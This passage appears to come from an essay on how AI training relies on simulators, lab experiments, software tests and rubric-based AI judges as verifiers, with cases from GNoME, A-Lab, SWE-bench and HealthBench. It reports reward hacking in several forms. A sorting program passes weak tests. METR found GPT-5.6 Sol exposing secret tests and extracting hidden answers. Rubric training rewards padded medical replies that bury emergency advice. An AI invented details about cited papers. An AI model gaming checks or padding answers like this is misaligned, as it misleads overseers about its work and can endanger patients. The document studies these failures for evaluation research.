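and so favours strategies with a large error as much as strategies that are good. Suppose 1,000 strategies are equally good and the simulator's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 point. The strategy that looks best will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With a million strategies, the gap is about 4.9 points, so a longer search makes the result more misleading. A learning controller can do worse than this, because it can steer the simulated machine into whatever conditions the simulator gets most wrong.

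Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collect such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one example of reward hacking, a program evolved ways to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and gentler forces scored better. One solution applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's number format, so the physics simulator recorded it as zero. The solution got a perfect score but would have killed the pilot.

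Between training runs, Degrave and colleagues varied the plasma properties they couldn't measure well, so that no strategy could rely on one exact value. They also ended the simulated run, with a penalty, when the plasma entered conditions they knew the simulator handled badly. Knowing where a simulator is wrong takes a plasma physicist, which supports Sutton's worry about what agents learn from simulators. But the physicists had to supply this knowledge only once, in the design of the simulator, not for every strategy.

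Some scoring programs make no errors. In AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in 2025, a person writes a scoring program and a rough first solution. Gemini reads some of the best solutions so far and proposes changes to the code. The scoring program runs each new version, and Gemini draws on the high-scoring versions in later proposals. Gemini is not retrained, so the improvement accumulates in the collection of programs.

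AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, and the best general method since 1969 had taken 49. Anyone can confirm the result exactly with algebra. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers and tested it in a simulator that replayed recorded workloads. Google reports that the rule recovers 0.7% of its computing capacity in real use. Novikov and colleagues say the main limitation is that AlphaEvolve needs an automatic scorer, which rules out problems that require experiments by hand.

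### New materials on a computer and in a furnace

Quantum calculations are the usual simulator for new materials. They estimate a crystal's energy by approximating how electrons settle around its atoms. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other materials with the same overall composition has lower energy. Suppose pure A and pure B each have an energy of 0 eV per atom and the compound AB has −1.0 eV per atom. Three parts A to one part B could separate into equal numbers of atoms of pure A and of AB, with an average energy of −0.5 eV per atom. A crystal of A₃B at −0.4 eV per atom would tend to break down into that mixture, while one at −0.6 would be stable.

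*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a DeepMind project that searched millions of candidate crystals for stable ones. A neural network, trained at first on about 69,000 known crystals, predicted which candidates would be stable. Quantum calculations checked the promising ones, and the results became training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of selected candidates that passed rose from under 6% to over 80%. GNoME added 381,000 stable crystals to the 48,000 already known.

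The loop is rather like AlphaGo Zero's, but with approximate quantum calculations in place of the exact rules of Go. Kirklin, Saal and colleagues (2015), in *The Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD)*, found that calculated energies differed from measured ones by 0.096 eV per atom on average. Measurements from different laboratories differed by 0.082, so some of the gap is experimental error. Errors partly cancel when similar compounds are compared, but choosing the most stable-looking of millions of candidates still tends to pick ones whose stability has been overestimated.

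Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals. This is good evidence that the calculations often work, though those crystals are 0.2% of the total. Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists who reviewed the list in 2024, found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make predicted materials. Robots mixed and heated powders, an X-ray instrument measured the product, and software identified what had formed. If less than half of the sample was the target, the system tried another recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 targets in 17 days. A December 2026 IT之家 article, *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*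 (roughly, "From idea to analysis, AI can now advance chemistry on its own"), gives a lower figure of 36 of 57.

The laboratory relied heavily on experts' published work. Of its 41 successes, 35 used recipes from models trained on published procedures, and only six depended on what the system learned from its own failures.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the measurements for all the reported products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new material. They had two main objections. First, the software had fitted the X-ray patterns badly, sometimes accepting a match that a trained crystallographer would have rejected. Second, the predictions assigned each element to its own fixed positions in the crystal, but two similar metals often share positions at random, and the disordered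 version was often a compound that chemists already knew.

The calculations favour ordered crystals because they describe a crystal at absolute zero, while furnaces are hot and heat favours disorder. If two metals share a position equally, the disorder lowers the free energy by $k_BT\ln 2$ for each shared position, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,200 kelvin, that is about 0.07 eV, which is easily enough to change which version of a crystal is more stable. The simulator's error therefore favoured compounds that looked new, and the experiment didn't catch it because the software that interpreted the results searched for the predicted compound.

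Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could have analysed the patterns better but maintained that the work had shown what an autonomous laboratory could do. The critics had the stronger argument on novelty. An experiment is only as reliable a check as the interpretation of its results, and here the critics supplied that expert judgment after publication.

### Laboratories that language models direct

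The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that biology progresses through experiments that cost time and money. Developers have responded by connecting language models to robots:

| Project | Experiments | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks | 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds | protein 40% cheaper, yield up 27% | little, by the companies' account |
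| Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one | 384, then 96, then 7 | 1, 37 and 6 successes | changed the plan, found the cause of failure, ran extra tests |
| AutoDNA | 11,382 instrument operations | stored data recovered without error | supplied chemicals, maintained machines |
| Claude's protein designs | designs for 15 targets | over 20% bound their target | wrote the first prompt |

Shetty, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describes the largest of these. The task was to make a protein outside living cells, in a mixture of many interacting ingredients. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* explains that intuition is a poor guide here because small changes can matter, and it isn't always obvious whether they will help or hurt. GPT-5 designed each batch, Ginkgo's robots mixed and measured it, and GPT-5 used the data to plan the next. Blotnick, in *Ginkgo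 Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement*, reports six rounds, which R&D World says took six months.

This is a nearly ideal case for using experiments as a verifier. The instrument measures a protein's fluorescence, and cost per gram is a single number that needs no interpretation. The 40% gain is over the previous best result, so it is a real improvement, but only on one well-studied kind of task.

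The chemistry project was more open-ended. Google and the Polish-founded company Molecule.one asked Gemini, connected to Molecule.one's system Maria, to find a valuable new reaction. Within three days it proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule to join two common building blocks of drugs. Maria planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and human chemists adjusted them. Almost all failed. The chemists analysed the products and found that two starting materials used in nearly every experiment reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the AI had foreseen. With that information, the system planned 96 more experiments, of which 37 worked.

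The system could not tell from the 383 failures what had gone wrong, so chemists had to diagnose the problem. According to IT之家, the researchers also found that the AI had invented details when interpreting papers it cited, and they don't yet plan to hand all the work over to it.

AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, writes data into DNA and reads it back. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (roughly, "How far can AI work in the laboratory?"), describes AI agents that choose chemicals, write the code for more than 20 kinds of instrument and adjust the procedure as results arrive. The check is unambiguous because the recovered file either matches the original or doesn't. But the project tests whether a system can carry out a long procedure, not whether it can discover anything.

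Instrument readings can also be misleading when nobody has misread them. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes agents that studied quantum effects in diamond. Their first experiment agreed with their prediction, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal was drifting. The agents treated the result as inconclusive, changed the measurement procedure and ran a second experiment, which met the same standard for success. The A-Lab needed this sort of caution, which here came from agents checking one another's work. This account comes from the abstract of a single study, so it doesn't establish how often agents would be this careful.

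Laboratory tests can clearly show whether someone has succeeded in designing a *binder*, a protein that sticks to a chosen target. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets with little human help after the first prompt, and their success rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. Adaptyv Bio, which tested the designs, describes the models as matching or exceeding human experts on many tasks, but it sells such tests and so benefits from that conclusion. Anthropic expects the method to work better with an expert guiding it. Such designs also use specialist structure-prediction programs trained largely on data from the Protein Data Bank.

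In most of these projects, the language model planned experiments but was not retrained on the results. Several start-ups want to use the laboratory as a training environment instead. Periodic Labs, whose founders include Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on GNoME, raised $300 million in September 2025. Its founders describe nature as the RL environment. Stan Kamil Jastrzębski of Molecule.one, whose own project completed three rounds in a month, hopes that a system able to run tens of thousands of rounds by itself would produce science unlike the human kind.

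The obstacle to training on laboratory experiments is speed. Ginkgo's 36,000 reactions in six months come to about 200 a day, while R1-Zero made roughly 640,000 attempts a day. At Ginkgo's pace, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would take more than 70 years. Each reaction gives a measured amount, which is more informative than a right-or-wrong result, and a company can build more laboratories. Even so, training from experiments alone looks impractical at present. Models are more likely to learn from text and simulators and use experiments sparingly. Medicine is slower still because the outcome that matters occurs in a patient.

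### The enzyme that Claude reported

In September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had made a biological discovery, and the claim drew the same kind of objection as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Scientists mostly accept that the DNA pattern Claude found exists, but they disagree about how new the finding was and how much human knowledge led to it.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists asked it to search public databases for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20.

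One AI agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats beside an enzyme's gene in raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that standard software misses such patterns because it looks only for features specified in advance. Finding an anomaly normally takes an expert examining the data.

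Checking that the repeats exist takes seconds, but finding out what they do requires experiments. People did all the experiments, according to Excélsior's *Anthropic presenta descubrimientos biológicos impulsados por IA*. Anthropic's laboratory found that infected bacteria produce the repeats as separate short RNAs, but it doesn't know what the system is for.

Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) traces the enzyme to a virus genome that other researchers published in 2021. They had identified the enzyme but not the repeats or the neighbouring gene. Anthropic ran the search ten more times, and Infobae's *Claude halló un sistema enzimático parecido a CRISPR* (2026) reports that none of those runs found the repeats again. In a separate test, models given the DNA directly in their prompt usually spotted the pattern, but one given it as files with analysis tools did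 so in only 32% of attempts. It often didn't read a stretch long enough to contain two repeats.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the same system. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) reports his account that the group had worked for four years and shared findings with Claude. Anthropic denied having used them. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre said that he had entered dissertation drafts and analyses into his private Claude account, but added, "I am not claiming that Anthropic deliberately took our work. I cannot demonstrate that."

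Mestre suggests that information about his work may have entered the model's training, or that the search may have involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous" implies. He considers the second explanation more plausible. The ten failed repeats slightly favor it, since a model that had learned about the system in training should have found it more readily, though a model that had learned about it only weakly could also have found it just once.

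Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives some support for the second explanation. He told CNN that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and he counts four of the six authors as senior experts in the field. They chose the enzyme family and the database, and they recognized that the report was worth testing. But Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks that letting a system judge what is interesting in the data is a real shift from asking it to analyse a given data set. That same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside another enzyme family. Their model was trained only on DNA, so a model can find the pattern without training on anyone's dissertation.

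Finkelstein expects Mestre's allegation to make many scientists think twice before they enter unpublished results into such tools.

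## Software: tests as an incomplete check

A computer can run a program in seconds and show exactly what it does, whereas a laboratory may need days to check an idea. Checking software is about as fast and cheap as checking a formal proof. But one run covers only one input, and most programs have to handle far more inputs than anyone could try, so programmers write test suites that try only a sample. When a suite supplies the reward, a model learns to satisfy the cases the suite's author thought of.

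### A sorting function that doesn't sort

Here are three tests for a function that should put a list of numbers in ascending order:

```
assert sort([1,2,3]) == [1,2,3]
assert sort([]) == []
assert sort([3,2,2,1]) == [1,2,2,3]
```

They come from Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, and they look sensible, since they cover a list already in order, an empty one and a reversed one with a repeated number. The following program, which is not from their paper, passes all three:

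```
def sort(arr):
    if arr and arr[0] > arr[-1]:
        return arr[::-1]
    return arr
```

The program reverses the list if the first number is larger than the last, and otherwise returns the list unchanged. It therefore returns `[2,1,3]` unsorted, and it correctly sorts only two of the 24 possible orders of four different numbers. Adding `[2,1,3]` as a fourth test would catch this program, but not one that looks up the four expected answers in a table.

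Let $Y$ be the set of correct programs and $Z$ the set of programs that pass the check. A check is *sound* if $Z \subseteq Y$, meaning every program that passes is correct, and *complete* if $Y \subseteq Z$, meaning every correct program passes. The three sorting tests are unsound. A test suite can also be incomplete, for example if it requires one particular wording of an error message.

### Faults in tests that experts had reviewed

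SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark for AI models, is built from real repairs to open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a user's report of a fault (an *issue*) with the proposed code change that fixed it (a *pull request*). The model gets the report and the unrepaired code, and its repair must pass tests that it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

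OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details that the problem description never mentioned. One suite imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

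These 138 were the problems most likely to be faulty, since a strong model kept failing them. The roughly 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the 500, and OpenAI reports no audit of the other 362.

OpenAI also found that the human solutions had leaked into the models' general training text. For some problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the programmer's fix or exact wording from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it named a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and the release that introduced it.

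OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents examined them, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a second review, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

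OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The programmers who wrote these tests wanted to check one particular change and had no reason to write tests for fairly judging every possible repair, so they weren't necessarily careless. Turning such tests into a fair standard takes a lot of expert work. OpenAI's 2024 review alone required about 5,100 assessments. This may help explain why Mercor hires more software engineers than any other kind of expert.

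### What a faulty test teaches

Developers also build training problems from issues and pull requests, with the programmers' tests as the reward. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the `get_annotation` problem. Eight repair the fault, but only two of those happen to use the name the tests require. GRPO, the update rule that DeepSeek used, gives those two a weight of +2.65 and the other 14 a weight of −0.38. The other six correct repairs therefore become less likely, just like the eight failures, and the model learns to guess or remember the name.

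Tests that are too loose cause the opposite error. Suppose that of 16 attempts, four sort properly, four pass by using the reversal trick and eight fail. All eight passing attempts get +1.00, so training strengthens the trick as much as real sorting. If the model finds the trick more easily than real sorting, more of the passing attempts will use it, and training will favour it.

This is reward hacking. The sorting trick could arise by accident, but a software agent often works on the same computer as its tests, so it may also be able to edit them or find the expected answers.

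METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

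| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The estimates range from a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks. Excluding the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle row is so uncertain. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, it thinks the model is not far ahead of its rivals, so the largest figure probably reflects the tests more than the model's ability.

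METR did not establish why the model cheats. Training on tests with gaps could cause this behaviour, but METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often it happens.

### Planting bugs and repairing them

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, tried to do without issue descriptions and tests that people had prepared for training. (Yuxiang Wei, the lead author, is not the Jason Wei of verifier's law.) One model with 32 billion parameters plays two roles in existing software projects:

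1. As the bug-planter, it explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and removes code or undoes earlier changes so that some tests fail.
2. It then deletes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug.
3. A program confirms that the original code passed, that the bug breaks something, and that every changed file contributes to the failure.
4. As the solver, the model receives the broken code and the missing tests, and must repair the code. It earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

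To guard against reward hacking, the program restores the original test files before grading, in case the solver has altered them. It also deletes the project's history, where the solver could look up the original code.

If the solver repairs the bug in a share $s$ of its attempts, the bug-planter earns

$$r_{\text{inject}}=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the checks in step 3 fail}\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-1.8\,s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

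When the solver makes eight attempts to repair a bug, the reward for planting it is 0.78 if one succeeds and 0.10 if four do. Rewarding the model only for planting a valid bug worked almost as well. The instructions mattered more than the exact reward. When Wei and colleagues asked only for bugs, the model mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1, and the solver learned least from those.

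The trained model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. It also outperformed a model trained on the same projects with human-written issues and tests. The faults in both benchmarks make the size of the gains uncertain, but the comparison between the two models is probably more reliable because both were scored on the same tests.

The method still relied heavily on programmers' work. Step 3 also requires the test files to exist in the original project, so the repairs were checked with tests that people had written for other purposes. The most successful version undid changes from the project's history, and the model was instructed to look for past bug fixes. The method therefore avoids paying for new tests by using the many that programmers have already written.

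Unlike in Go, more self-play may not help here. Wei and colleagues point out that a clever enough bug-planter could add code that fails at random, then scramble the whole project so that nobody could find the fault. It could set the failure rate to maximize its own reward while the solver learned nothing. It could also stick to one narrow kind of problem, such as multiplying ever longer numbers. These strategies are theoretical, and the proposed remedies are to limit the self-play and to base the bugs on large, varied collections of real code.

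### Replacing the tests with a specification

A *specification* states what must be true of the output for every permitted input. For sorting, it needs two conditions:

$$\text{out}[i]\le\text{out}[j]\ \text{ for all } i<j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{count}(v,\text{out})=\text{count}(v,\text{in})\ \text{ for every value } v$$

The first condition requires the output to be in order, and the second requires it to contain the same numbers as the input. The reversal program breaks the first condition on `[2,1,3]`, so nobody could prove that it meets the specification.

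Wilf and colleagues used Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs against specifications, much as Lean checks proofs. A proposer writes new specifications, and a solver with 3 billion parameters makes ten attempts at each, writing both the program and the hints that Verus needs to prove it correct. The solver then trains on the attempts that Verus accepted. The proposer's prompt includes earlier specifications, labeled by how often the solver succeeded, to steer the difficulty of new ones.

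Verus is sound but not complete, so it sometimes rejects a correct program because it can't prove it correct. A training rule such as GRPO would penalize these programs, so Wilf and colleagues trained the solver to imitate only its successes.

| Problems solved in one attempt (%) | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system (AlphaVerus), no training | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Training on the starting problems only | 11.0 | 11.0 |
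| Self-play with new specifications | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| The same, without checking solutions | 11.3 | 7.8 |

MBPP and HumanEval are sets of short programming tasks to which other researchers had added specifications. Without the verifier, training on the extra problems was not clearly better than training on the starting set, and it was worse on HumanEval. With the verifier, raising the number of new specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000 lifted the MBPP score from 21.8% to 32.0% but left the HumanEval score at about 14%. The tasks and the model were small, so the experiment provides little evidence about large programs.

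### Who writes the specification

In this experiment the model wrote the new specifications, starting from 274 that other researchers had translated from an earlier collection of verified programs. Software discarded more than half of the new ones as badly formed, but nothing tested whether anyone would want the programs that the rest described. This hardly matters for training, just as AlphaProof could train on mistranslated theorems, but it matters a lot when someone intends to use the program.

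*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given `[1,2,3,2,4]`, one user wants `[1,2,3,4]` and another `[1,3,4]`, which drops the repeated number entirely. A verifier can confirm that a program meets either specification, but only the user knows which one is right.

Experts can also write or approve a bad specification. For a function that finds the elements two lists share, GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring only that every element in the result appear in both lists and that none appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check caught the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification still accepted them.

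That check needs some examples of correct outputs. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, gets them by proposing tests and asking the user to accept or reject each one. It favours inputs on which different versions of the program disagree. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

Answering questions about what a program should do is much less work than writing a test suite, and it doesn't require a programmer. For payroll software, an accountant might be the better choice. According to *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), translating informal intent into the right specification becomes the bottleneck as AI agents get better at writing code and proofs. Dependence on expert programmers may therefore shrink while dependence on people who understand the program's purpose remains.

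### Code that passes but that nobody would accept

A program can meet its specification and still be badly designed, hard to change or full of repetition. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some had poor code quality, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the fault.

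That figure accounts for the maintainers' own inconsistency. When they reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted, they approved only 68%, so expert judgment is also a noisy standard. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of repairs that the maintainers accepted hardly changed, but many more repairs passed the tests and failed only on code quality. We would expect this if training had improved what the tests measure and little else, though comparing two models can't establish that.

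Findings on code already in use are more mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 accepted and proposed changes in real projects, about 90% of them from five commercial AI agents.

*Not All Agents Are Equal*, which tracked each merged change for 90 days, reports larger differences among agents than between agents and people on several measures of quality and maintenance. AI-written code is therefore not uniformly worse than human code. But *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that agents' accepted repairs often contained duplicated text and overly complicated logic, and concluded that acceptance alone does not show that code is good.

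Developers could turn some of these measures into rewards, since software can count duplicated text in seconds. But it takes months to find out whether a change causes trouble later, which is far too slow for training like R1-Zero's.

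## Can rubrics and AI judges replace expert graders?

Developers can learn something useful about code by counting duplicated lines, but a reply to a worried patient has nothing comparable to count. They often have an AI judge score such replies against a rubric. If this works well enough, experts need to write the criteria only once, or perhaps not at all, and never have to read the answers.

### From a checklist to a reward

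Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the usual method. Each problem comes with a list of criteria, and criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$. The AI judge reads an answer and marks each criterion as met ($c_j=1$) or not met ($c_j=0$). The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earned:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Verifiable-reward training is the special case of rubric grading with a single criterion that a program checks. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

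A rubric for the 58-year-old with the tight chest might have one essential and two important criteria. Answer A reads, "Call an ambulance now, and don't drive yourself." Answer B is a tidy page about heartburn, strained muscles and angina that lists symptoms to watch for and suggests booking an appointment.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
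| Names other symptoms to watch for | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains what can cause a tight chest | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Answer B omits the advice that a doctor would care about most, yet it gets the higher reward. If half the attempts in a group look like A and half like B, GRPO gives every B a weight of +1 and every A a weight of −1, so the model learns to stop telling such patients to go to hospital. Raising the essential weight to 1.5 would put A ahead, but adding one more important criterion that only B meets would put B ahead again.

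### What this reward did to medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that this happens in practice. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and scored it in two ways. *Coverage* is its score on HealthBench criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble those used to reward it in training. *Appropriateness* is its score on criteria written by practising doctors and not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

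| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

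The researchers found the cause by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The reward therefore favoured padding before any training.

To fix this, the researchers propose ProRubric, which groups the criteria by stage of the consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if the answer does something harmful. In the chest example, a rubric could group symptoms with causes and cancel that group's points for any answer that delays urgent care. Answer B would then get 0, and answer A would keep its 0.42.

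ProRubric recovered only part of the loss. Points still add up across groups, so extra material raises the score, and the answers remained about three times as long as the untrained model's.

An AI judge scored both measures, and no doctor read these answers. However, when two AI judges from different companies compared the medical answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. For creative writing, both almost always preferred the model trained on the weighted sum, so the damage depends on the field.

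### How closely AI judges agree with doctors

OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria developed by 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. In a separate part of the project that tests the grading, physicians marked whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these marks. At least two physicians marked each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them.

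Simple agreement can be misleading here. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that marked everything as met would agree with them on 77% of marks while catching no failures. HealthBench therefore uses macro-F1, which, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" is high only if the judge finds most of the met criteria and is usually right when it marks one as met. The judge that marked everything as met would get a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

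HealthBench's AI judge, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against physicians. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the judge. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, AI judges scored slightly lower, between 0.667 and 0.674 against physicians on 52 of the original conversations. Physicians scored 0.728 against one another.

An AI judge that agrees with doctors almost as often as doctors agree with each other may be good enough to test a finished model, but training demands more of the judge. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in marks to differences between individual physicians, and 81.8% to neither the physician nor the criterion. Much of the disagreement therefore varies from case to case, and asking more doctors would average some of it out. A single AI judge may make the same mistake every time, and RL reinforces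 whatever answers exploit that mistake.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared a judge from the same family as the one that had given the rewards with a judge from another company. Before training, the first judge passed the answer and the second failed it on about a quarter of the doctors' criteria. After training, this happened on nearly half. This is some evidence that agreement measured on ordinary answers can overstate a judge's reliability on answers from a model that has trained against it.

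Clearer, more complete questions would also reduce disagreement among doctors. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked needed information or was ambiguous, but did not rise when the medical question was uncertain. For instance, a fever means something different at three weeks old than at three years old, so doctors may disagree if the conversation doesn't give the child's age.

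### Who has to write the criteria

AI marking is very cheap once a rubric exists. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), an AI judge marked roughly 12,800 answers against criteria that experts had prepared, for about $12 in total. The remaining question is whether experts need to write the rubrics.

Gunjal and colleagues compared several options by training a model with 7 billion parameters on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing it on 1,000 others.

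| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers, without RL | 20.4 |
| RL, judge without a rubric | 23.9 |
| RL, judge compares each answer with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| RL, model-written rubric | 32.0 |
| RL, physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| RL, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' when the model could see a good reference answer. This is a little surprising because physicians also wrote the test rubrics, which should have favoured their training rubrics. The 1.1-point gap is too small to matter, since a similar run elsewhere in the paper scored 37.2%.

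Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial because the score was lower without reference answers. The evidence for this is mixed. In another comparison, a model trained with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers scored 34.2%, almost the same as with physicians' rubrics. Where experts wrote or approved the reference answers, using them still relies on experts but changes what they contribute. The test also measures something close to coverage, so it can't show which rubrics lead to safer advice.

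Later work also found that models write usable rubrics, but that these tend to be lenient. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to behave safely, compared rubrics from three models with a human-revised version on 200 training cases. The scores followed broadly similar patterns, but the revised rubrics were generally stricter. GPT-5.1's scores differed from the human-revised ones by 0.115 on average, about as much as its rubrics differed from one attempt to the next (0.120).

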